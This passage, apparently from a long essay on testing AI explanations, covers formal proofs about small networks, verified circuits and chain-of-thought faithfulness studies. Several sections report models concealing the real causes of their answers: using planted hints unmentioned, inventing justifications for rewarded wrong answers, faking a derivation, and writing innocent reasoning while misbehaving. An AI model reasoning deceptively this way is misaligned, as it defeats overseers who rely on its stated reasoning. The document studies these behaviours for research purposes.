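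SHAP scores a feature by how much learning its value changes the expected rate, averaged over the possible orders of learning the features. Learning first that this person is an existing customer lowers the expected rate from 5.5% to 5%. Learning it second, after the guarantor, raises the expected rate from 4.5% to 5%. The two changes cancel, so the one feature that settles the rate scores zero. The guarantor, which makes no difference to what an existing customer pays, scores −0.5. The scores add up as completeness requires, but anyone who used them to find out why this customer pays 5% would get the wrong answer.

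Exactness has a drawback, because the definition covers every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur, such as a five-year-old with a thirty-year mortgage. An abductive explanation may therefore include features needed only to rule out impossible people. The tolerance in Anchors can be an advantage in such cases.

A more basic limit is that abductive explanations depend only on which output the model gives for each input. Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same abductive explanations, even if they compute those outputs differently. For the applicant with all three advantages, we can prove that income alone was enough and that the guarantor and the record together were enough, but neither proof shows which of them the model relied on.

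### Turning an account of the internals into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to use a model's internals in the proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLPs, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They examined one closely and found that it uses a simple algorithm, attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. Measurements on the other models were consistent with the same algorithm.

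They then used this account to prove theorems of the form

$$\Pr\nolimits_t\big[M(t)=\max(t)\big]\;\ge\; b,$$

where $M$ is one of the trained models, $t$ is a random sequence of four numbers and $b$ is the guaranteed accuracy. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on a model's weights never overestimates its accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, run on the weights of a particular model. The calculation makes up almost all of the proof, so its number of arithmetic operations serves as the proof's length. The other score is tightness, which is $b$ divided by the model's true accuracy.

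The explanation of the model's internals shows where the calculation can take shortcuts. For any part left unexplained, the proof uses the values that would make the model perform worst. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the theorem but can't make it false.

The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences, without using any understanding of how the model works. This takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy, which is 99.92% on average. A second proof treats the attention pattern, the copying and a direct path from the last number to the output as separate parts. It shows that the model must be right about a sequence if it is right about certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers. This cuts the work to about 34 million operations and still guarantees accuracy of at least 95.3%. Shorter proofs also rely on the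 finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. One of the best needs about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

Both scores matter, because brute force gives a perfectly tight bound without explaining anything, and an empty proof is very short but guarantees nothing. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to use more understanding of the model. They also compared proofs that simplify the attention scores to a single direction representing size. Among proofs of the same kind and length, the bound was generally tighter for models in which that simplification was more accurate. The tightness of the bound therefore offers a measure of faithfulness that doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing.

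A loose bound is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right about everything important and leave many small errors that the proof can't bound tightly. Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless and regard them as the main obstacle. For example, the direct path contributes almost nothing to the models' answers, but one standard way of bounding the errors from simplifying it reduced the guaranteed accuracy to about 0.0003%. A more careful bound on the same errors brought the guarantee back to 63%.

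Proofs must also account for how errors combine. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and simplifying each matrix separately introduces a small error. In practice these errors mostly don't build up when the matrices combine, but the researchers had no short explanation of why, so they had to assume the worst possible combination in the proof. That was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and made the guarantee worthless. The researchers suspect that many networks have no short, understandable reason for such errors to stay small. Estimates of what typically happens could replace worst-case guarantees, but this would give up some of the certainty that makes proofs attractive.

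### Guarantees for circuits

Researchers usually test a circuit by running it on sample inputs and comparing its outputs with the full network's. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for a proof that covers every input in a small neighbourhood $Z$ of the samples. If $f_G$ is the full network and $f_C$ is the circuit, with everything outside the circuit held at fixed values, the requirement is

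$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert \le \delta \quad\text{for every } z\in Z,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference they will tolerate. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then pass it to a verifier, a program that can bound a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. To find a circuit, they start with the full network and delete components one at a time, keeping each deletion only if the verifier can still certify the match.

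They compared this with the same search using only sample inputs. The share of circuits found by sampling that met the requirement throughout the neighbourhood was 46.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 19.2% on handwritten digits, and 9.5% on runway images for steering an aircraft. All the circuits found with the verifier met the requirement, and they were only slightly larger. For the photographs, they contained about 19 of the network's 72 filters on average, compared with 16 for sampling. But each search with the verifier took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling.

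Deleting components one at a time can also leave a circuit that is bigger than it needs to be. In a toy network that Hadad and colleagues describe, one component supplies the right answer and two others supply identical signals that cancel each other out. Deleting either of the two ruins the output, so a search that removes single components keeps both, even though deleting them together would do no harm. The researchers prove that this can't happen under a stricter requirement, in which the circuit must also keep working when the rest of the network takes any values it could produce over a suitable region. Adding components to a faithful circuit then never makes it unfaithful, and the search always ends with a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed without making it unfaithful.

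The network with 72 filters is the largest they handled, and their digit classifier has just 31 neurons. Today's verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes dividing the problem up by simplifying a transformer one block at a time, issuing a certificate that bounds the error in each block, and combining the certificates into a bound for the whole model. If no block can enlarge the differences it receives, the errors at worst add up. But if blocks can enlarge them, the problem of compounding errors arises again. If each of 12 blocks could double a difference, the combined bound would have to allow for an error in the first block growing 2,048-fold by the end.

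In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but only after changing the model. The task was to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. Somani could verify a circuit directly in a tiny transformer with about 8,000 parameters, but attempts to find a circuit and then verify it failed at GPT-2's size. Somani instead used a model with simpler mathematical operations, removed its normalization layers, and replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs. A solver then proved that a circuit with three connections chose the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that each connection was necessary for some of them.

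The guarantee applies to the rebuilt model and those prompts. It covers only the choice between the two marks, so the model might score some other word higher than both. The success on quotation marks did not extend to a very similar task, matching square and curly brackets, where the only circuit that was exactly right kept all 144 attention heads.

In one of Somani's failures, ordinary retraining restored the small model's performance after a program replaced an attention head, but information now bypassed the program. Anyone inspecting the model would have seen a readable program in the right place and correct answers, and could easily have concluded that the program produced them. Somani had to change the training so that the model could not do the task without the program.

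Work on unmodified models of this size proves something different. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, start from the worry that adding or removing a few example inputs can change which circuit a search finds. They repeat the search many times on random subsets of the examples, and keep a component only if it appears in nearly all the resulting circuits. If each run omits any given example with probability $p$, and a component's chance of appearing must exceed $\tau$, its place in the circuit is certain to survive

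$$r=\left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

changes to the list of examples, apart from a small statistical risk that comes from estimating these chances. With $p=0.9$ and $\tau=0.95$, for example, that means any five additions, deletions or replacements.

They applied the method to the smallest version of GPT-2 and to several image classifiers. The stable circuits were often much smaller and did better on unfamiliar images, partly because the method dropped neurons that reflected accidental associations, such as one for birds in a circuit for crocodiles. The method guarantees that a circuit is stable, but a stable circuit can still be wrong. If almost every photograph of a crocodile also showed water, a neuron for water could stay in the circuit however the examples were shuffled.

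The guarantees in this work are narrowest for the largest networks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) concludes that both compact proofs and provable circuits still work only on small models. It adds that these methods certify how a model or circuit behaves but don't identify a single true circuit.

### Explanations that can be run

Ordinary users can rarely read a proof about a network, so people will want explanations of the proofs as well. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) describes a small network trained to explain certificates, the records that a verification program produces to support its results. A second network tries to rebuild the certificate from the explanation alone, and an ordinary program compares the rebuilt certificate with the original. About 90% of the explanations passed, compared with 76.1% of those written by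 prompted language models. The comparison works because the certificate is available in full and has an exact meaning.

A language model's reasoning has no such certificate. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) proposes testing the explanation by running it. The model writes its reasoning as a series of steps that must not reveal the final answer or any intermediate result. A separate system receives only the steps, without the original question, and tries to carry them out. If it gets the right answer, Yang counts the explanation as trustworthy. This system provides much less assurance than a proof checker because it is partly a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which interprets the steps while conventional tools handle operations such as arithmetic.

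Yang tested the method on 200 questions from each of six standard collections, using four ways of prompting the model to reason. On school arithmetic problems, the executor reproduced an average of 98.1% of the model's correct answers. On questions that require combining facts from several sources, it reproduced only 38.5%, because the steps didn't contain the facts. On a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, the model was about 70% accurate whether it was asked for an ordinary chain of thought or for a plan first. But the executor failed on 4.2% of the correct answers with an ordinary chain of thought and on 54.3% with a plan.

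The test measures whether an explanation is sufficient to reach the answer, although Yang presents these failures as a measure of unfaithfulness. Claude's account of 36 + 59 would pass, since schoolbook addition gives 95 whether or not Claude used it. A faithful explanation might also fail, because a model could describe its steps accurately but leave out a remembered fact that the executor needs.

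The test is still useful to someone who wants a method that works. A student can learn addition from Claude's explanation, and an engineer can reuse a procedure that another system has run successfully, whether or not the model followed it.

The most informative results about the models themselves may be the cases where a model's answer was wrong but its explanation led to the right one. On the same puzzles, the small model GPT-4.1-nano got 65 of the 200 questions wrong, but the executor reached the right answer from the model's explanations for 16 of those. Either the executor repaired faulty steps, or the steps were sound and the model did not get its answer by following them correctly.

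## Testing a model's own explanations against its behaviour

Yang's test can't show whether a model followed its own explanation. Changing the question and checking whether the answer changes gives more direct evidence. If a model attributes a loan refusal to the applicant's low income, raising the income should change the decision, and changing a detail that is irrelevant according to the explanation should not. These tests don't require access to activations, so researchers can run them on any model that answers questions, including closed commercial models.

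### Planting a hint

In the best-known version of this test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. They then ask again with a cue added to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, they know one cause of its new answer, because nothing else in the prompt has changed. They count the chain of thought as faithful if it mentions the professor, and as unfaithful if it argues for C without doing so. They exclude questions on which the answer stays the same.

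Turpin and colleagues brought this test to wide attention in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of their cues, in which they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The pattern never appeared in the models' explanations, which gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

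In 2025 Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Some of the hints were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or an answer in fake metadata. Others were more troubling, such as a message that gave the correct answer and told the model it had gained unauthorized access to the system. Claude mentioned the more troubling hints 41% of the time and R1 19%. Unfaithful chains of thought were on average substantially longer than faithful ones, so the models were not leaving hints out to save space.

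Anthropic then trained Claude to make more use of its chain of thought on difficult mathematics and coding problems. At first this raised the rate at which Claude mentioned the hint, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but further training never raised it above 28% on one set and 20% on the other. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and they often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right. Anthropic adds that the questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought, and that on harder tasks it might be more difficult for a model to leave out its real reasons.

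The percentages depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. Barez and colleagues cite 59% for R1, the same model that scored 39% with Anthropic's hints. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, scored chains of thought with two automatic judges. One rated 69.7% of them faithful and the other 82.6%. The judges differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appeal to a model's tendency to please the user. The rankings stayed the same under both judges, so the test is better for comparisons than for measuring how often a model's explanations are faithful.

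Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on where the hint appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 models from eight families, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, using cues that revealed a preference. The models tailored their answers to it. Twelve of them were more likely to mention a preference the user had only implied than one stated outright in the output of a tool, such as a search. The other three, two GPT-OSS models and a small Gemma 4, did the opposite. With more reasoning effort, the GPT-OSS models mentioned cues more often wherever they appeared, but the differences remained. These differences are a problem for anyone who monitors AI agents by reading their reasoning, because agents get much of their information from tools.

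### The same question the other way round

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ordinary questions to test whether models also give unfaithful explanations when nobody plants a hint to influence them. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. The same reasoning should have led it to answer yes when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. But it usually answered no again, this time arguing that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

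They built 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards yes or towards no on questions of that type, and the lean had to favour the wrong answer on the question where it did worse. These are some of the results:

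| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (before instruction training) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Arcuschin and colleagues think that these models lean towards an answer before they start reasoning and then find arguments for it. Probes could partly detect this leaning in the model's activations before the chain of thought began. Models also sometimes changed the facts to suit the answer, for example by giving the same film different release dates in the two responses. Arcuschin and colleagues have not ruled out the possibility that each wording leads the model to recall different facts.

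The paired questions detect unfaithfulness only when a model contradicts itself, so a model that answers both questions correctly passes, however it reached its answers. The last row therefore doesn't show that 99.96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations are faithful, and the same model mentioned Anthropic's hints only a quarter of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues describe consistent behaviour as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

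### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues first argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless someone verifies it. They set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the stated reasoning and not on some other cause, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They relax the last requirement somewhat, because a chain of thought can faithfully report bad reasoning. They don't require a description of every internal computation, but a chain of thought that omits a hint that reverses the answer fails the third requirement, because such a hint is clearly a critical cause.

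They worry because many people rely on chains of thought as explanations. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers that involve chains of thought, and found that 217 had a method or safety argument that depends on the text accurately describing the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A transformer performs many computations in parallel, so a short text that presents them one after another will always leave some out. A chain of thought might correctly describe part of the model's reasoning without mentioning the professor. Zaman and Srivastava ran the hint test on three small models, and it flagged at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful in every setting. They then tested the flagged chains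 in other ways.

In one test, the researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text must have contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of the flagged cases in many settings, and in up to 72% with two larger models. In another test, they trained a model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the small models, at least half of the cases they could assess contained a step that affected the answer.

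They also measured how much of the hint's influence passes through the text. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading question $x$ and reasoning $c$. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint, and $c_h$ the reasoning the model writes when it sees the hint. The direct and indirect effects are the averages of

$$p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(x,c_h)-p(x,c).$$

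Suppose the hinted answer normally has a probability of 10%. The probability rises to 30% when the hint is added but the model keeps the reasoning it wrote without the hint, and to 35% when the hint is removed but the model is given the reasoning it wrote with the hint. The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect of the professor's hint for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although none of these chains of thought mentioned the professor.

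So the text had some influence on the decision, but this doesn't make it an accurate account of that decision. If a model builds a weak case for C because a professor favours C, the weak case may well have a large indirect effect, and the reader will still believe that the evidence alone decided the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava's remaining evidence comes from sampling many responses to the same question. They argue that if models omit a hint only because they are compressing their reasons, some of the responses should mention it. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses did so was close to 90% for one small model and below 50% for the other two. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that mentions the hint in only one response out of ten has about an 81% chance ($1-0.9^{16}$) of mentioning it at least once in 16, but a user normally sees one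 response. Zaman and Srivastava put more weight on the differences between hints. When the answer was in metadata, sampling more responses hardly raised this chance for the small models, which suggests that those omissions were real unfaithfulness even by Zaman and Srivastava's standard.

Some chains of thought also contain false statements, which can't be excused as omissions. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but a trace of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

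Much of the dispute is over the meaning of "faithfulness", which includes completeness for Barez and colleagues but not for Zaman and Srivastava. Zaman and Srivastava say they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and both groups recommend checking them by other methods. I think Zaman and Srivastava are right that when a chain of thought omits a hint, that doesn't show the rest of the text is false. But a reader still can't conclude that a professor's opinion or a patient's race didn't affect the answer just because the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

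### Predicting the next answer

As models improve, they follow planted hints less often, so the hint test has less to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. They propose testing instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next, a property known as simulatability.

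They took cases from seven well-known datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model might read a patient's details, decide whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its decision. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar patient who differs in at most two details, and guesses what the first model will decide. It guesses once with only the first model's original answer, and once with the explanation as well. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

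$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

Suppose a predictor is right about 80 patients out of 100 without explanations and 87 with them. The gain is 7 percentage points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 35%. If it had gone from 50 to 57, the NSG would be only 14%. A score of 100% means explanations make every prediction correct, and a negative score means they make the predictor less accurate. The score is a net figure, so the predictor that went from 80 to 87 might have corrected ten mistakes and made three new ones.

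Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations improved predictions of its answers, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among commercial models. NSG varied widely by subject; it averaged 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. For two models that the researchers sampled repeatedly, a perfect predictor could have scored at most 77.8% and 91.0%, but the models' explanations reached only about 35%.

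Some explanations led predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it does this to all five predictors. In the results they list, the share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 6.4% and GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men, which nothing in its original explanation suggested it would do.

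A good explanation might help a predictor even if its writer had no special information about the model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. For the GPT-5 family, for example, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged information, meaning that a model can draw on facts about itself that outsiders lack.

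The advantage is real but small, since outsiders' explanations achieved nearly nine tenths or more of the gain in every family. Most of what helps the predictor is therefore a sensible account of how any capable model would treat such a case. Part of the advantage may come from the model's chain of thought, which outsiders didn't see. This can't explain the advantage in the Gemma 3 family, whose models don't write a chain of thought before answering, but that family also had the smallest advantage.

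### Does the explanation contain enough?

An explanation can improve predictions and still leave out most of what determined the answer. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests this by asking models to pick the three factors that mattered most from a fixed list. It then measures how often the output stays the same when a factor is the only changeable information left in the prompt, and whether it stays the same without that factor. The models' rankings partly agreed with these measurements, but the three factors a model named were not reliably the three strongest.

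Free text is harder to test in this way, because there is no obvious way to keep what an explanation mentions and remove everything else. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, get around this by having the model generate the test cases. The model answers a question and explains its answer. Then it receives only the explanation and writes other inputs that could have led to the same explanation. Finally it answers these new inputs, and the researchers compare the answers with the original one. In symbols, an explanation $e$ of the model's output for an input $x$ is sufficient if

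$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x')\,p(x'\mid e)\,dx',$$

where $y$ is the output and $x'$ ranges over the other inputs that fit the explanation. They call their measure of this SCSuff, for self-consistent sufficiency.

Suppose a model refuses a loan and explains that the applicant's income is low. Asked to describe other applicants it would refuse for the same reason, it invents ten, but then approves four of them because they have guarantors. Low income was evidently not the whole reason for the refusal.

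Whether an explanation counts as sufficient can depend on the choice of test cases. If none of the people with low incomes have a guarantor, "low income" is a sufficient explanation, but if half of them do, it is not. Nguyen and colleagues prove that whenever the inputs that fit an explanation don't all produce the same output, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. Letting the model supply the distribution should favour the model, because the test cases then reflect the model's own interpretation of the explanation. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient. Scores were only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy, so larger models alone are unlikely to fix the problem.

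These findings are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues. Knowing that low income counted against the applicant makes the next decision easier to guess, even if it doesn't determine that decision. An NSG of about a third also means the predictors still got roughly two thirds of the difficult cases wrong.

### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers who can measure whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour can also reward the model for writing explanations that do. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) ask a model the same question with and without a cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought to state the cue's influence, trying up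 to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the chains of thought that led to correct predictions more likely and the others less likely. This discourages the model from concealing the cue's influence, but not from following the cue.

A model could cheat by claiming that every cue influenced it. Hase and Potts therefore score the simulator by

$$\sqrt{\text{recall}\times\text{specificity}},$$

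where recall is the share of real influences it detects and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identifies. A model that always confesses would give perfect recall but a specificity of zero, for a total score of zero. Training improved this score by about 35 points, and it also helped with six cues the model had never seen in training.

The improvement did not extend to cues that argue against an answer instead of for one. When Hase and Potts replaced the cues with varied questions on related topics, training improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. Training made the model much better at reporting one kind of influence, but only slightly better at giving reasons that apply to other questions.

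More frequent acknowledgements of cues may also be misleading. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses steering to make a model acknowledge cues, but warns that the model may then acknowledge cues it didn't use, or start using cues it would otherwise have ignored. Even with steering, models used cues without acknowledging them at rates from about 0.19 to 0.77, depending on the cue. Rewarding chains of thought for looking harmless is riskier still. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained this way learned to write innocent reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

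Another worry is that training only teaches a model to recite facts about itself. Training also changes how the model behaves, so its explanations might describe how it behaved before training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models to answer questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" The correct answers came from the original model and stayed the same throughout training. A second part of the training kept the model's behaviour close to the original, though the behaviour still drifted a little.

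The trained models usually described their current behaviour instead of repeating memorized training answers. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B either way. A model that had memorized its training answers would report that removing the hint changes A to B, while a model describing its current behaviour would report that the hint makes no difference. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on whether to refuse a request. The explanations did not usually match the new behaviour when Guo and colleagues left out the part of the training that limited drift.

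They also tried activation patching between questions, and found that patches which changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.527 in a model trained without the limit on drift. This is some of the best evidence that explanations can be grounded in what a model does. But it covers only short answers about a factor the question has already pointed out, which is much easier than working out which factors mattered.

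### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use by running models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. They had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out surprising responses and investigate them by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 wrote that a function called with 10 and 2 returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs apparently caused the mistake, which Gemma 3 made in 26 of 30 attempts when they were named "max" and "min" but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

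Each investigation produced claims about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to judge such claims about themselves. The training improved their judgements on new investigations, on conversations from a different source, and on hint tests, which the training had not targeted. Earlier work of this kind had shown improvement only in settings very similar to those used in training.

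The trained models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts but had no special knowledge of those models. Models trained on data about another model also predicted its behaviour as well as that model, trained on the same data, predicted its own. Karvonen and colleagues therefore found no evidence that models have privileged information about themselves, whereas Mayne and colleagues did. But Karvonen and colleagues compared two small models after training, using yes-or-no questions, while Mayne and colleagues compared explanations that larger models had written without special training. An advantage of two or three points could also be hard to detect in a smaller experiment. The evidence that models know something special about the causes of their answers is mixed so far, and any benefit to the reader seems modest.

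Yes-or-no predictions have little practical value, since anyone who can ask the question can usually edit the prompt and see what happens. People want an explanation that names a cause they hadn't thought of. After Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write such explanations, the larger model's accuracy at attributing its answers to hints rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On new investigations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

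Karvonen and colleagues also gave a predictor access to three tools that read a model's activations: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders, and sparse autoencoders with a written label for each feature. None of the tools made the predictor more accurate than the transcript alone did. Their output usually mentioned both the detail that an edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The descriptions may still have been accurate about what the activations represented.

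### When different computations give the same answers

All of these tests judge an explanation by what the model does. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly define an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not about internal computation. To draw conclusions about computation from behaviour, a tester needs something like the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption behind many tests of faithfulness. The toy network with two equally good interpretations shows why matching predictions are not enough.

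Language models complicate the assumption in other ways. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers, and different explanations, to the same prompt. Small changes, such as removing a comma, can also change an answer. If a model switches from B to C after an edit, the edit may have removed a reason for B, or the change in wording alone may have caused the switch. Running each version of the prompt many times, as Karvonen and colleagues did, helps separate the edit's effect from chance. Trying several wordings helps show whether the switch depends on the wording. Neither method can distinguish two computations that respond to every edit in the same way.

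Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying, as taught in school, correctly predicts that changing 59 to 58 will change the answer to 94. It also correctly predicts the answer to every other sum that Claude gets right. A tester could look for sums on which carrying and the two parallel paths would produce different mistakes. But if Claude makes no mistakes on those sums, the tester can't tell from its answers which method it used.

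## Testing explainers on facts planted or measured in advance

When a model's behaviour can't show whether an explanation is right, researchers can test the explainer on facts they already know. They might plant a fact by training a secret word into the model, or measure one by changing an activation and recording what the model then writes. They can then count correct answers instead of judging whether an explanation sounds reasonable.

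Even when researchers know the right answer, an explainer may match it just by reconstructing the input and inferring the rest. For example, it could recover the word "Paris" from the activations and supply France from its own knowledge. To rule this out, researchers need a fact that is absent from the input, unknown to the explainer and hard to guess.

### How explainers take in activations

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, needs no training. A researcher runs the target model on some text, copies the activation of the last token, and pastes it into a second model while that model reads a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The second model then continues the sentence. It can often use the pasted activation if it is a copy of the target, because its own activations have the same format. Otherwise, the researcher first has to fit a mapping between the two models.

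*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) instead trained the second model to answer questions and gave it the activations of every token at one layer.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) expanded this training to about a million examples and called the resulting models activation oracles. About 64,000 of the examples are questions about the target's instructions, as in LatentQA. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the other 600,000, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the place an activation came from. These examples need no labels because the answers are already in the text.

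The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, one for each activation. At each placeholder, the researchers scale the target's activation $v$ to the length of the oracle's own activation $h$ and add it:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

If $h$ has length 50 and $v$ has length 400, the added vector has length 50 and points in the direction of $v$. When $h$ was replaced with $v$ instead, activations at those positions grew by up to 100,000 times during training.

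### Answering from the input text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether earlier tests had required explainers to read anything beyond the input. In a standard test of simple facts, the target model reads a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the explainer receives the activations and must name the country's currency. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which an ordinary copy of the same model received the text and the question but no activations.

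With Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA explainer was right 64% of the time on average, Patchscopes 38%, and the text-only baseline 64%. With Ministral, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. Explainers that drew useful extra information from the activations should have beaten the baseline, and neither did. This doesn't prove that they failed to use the target's knowledge, but the test can't show that they used it.

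The explainers had no access to the text, so they must have got the relevant parts of it from the activations. To find out how much of the text the activations contained, Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama and asked it the same questions. With reconstructions from every token's activations, Llama again averaged about 64%. Reconstructions from a single activation were rougher, but they still matched Patchscopes on about half of the six kinds of fact.

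### Invented people

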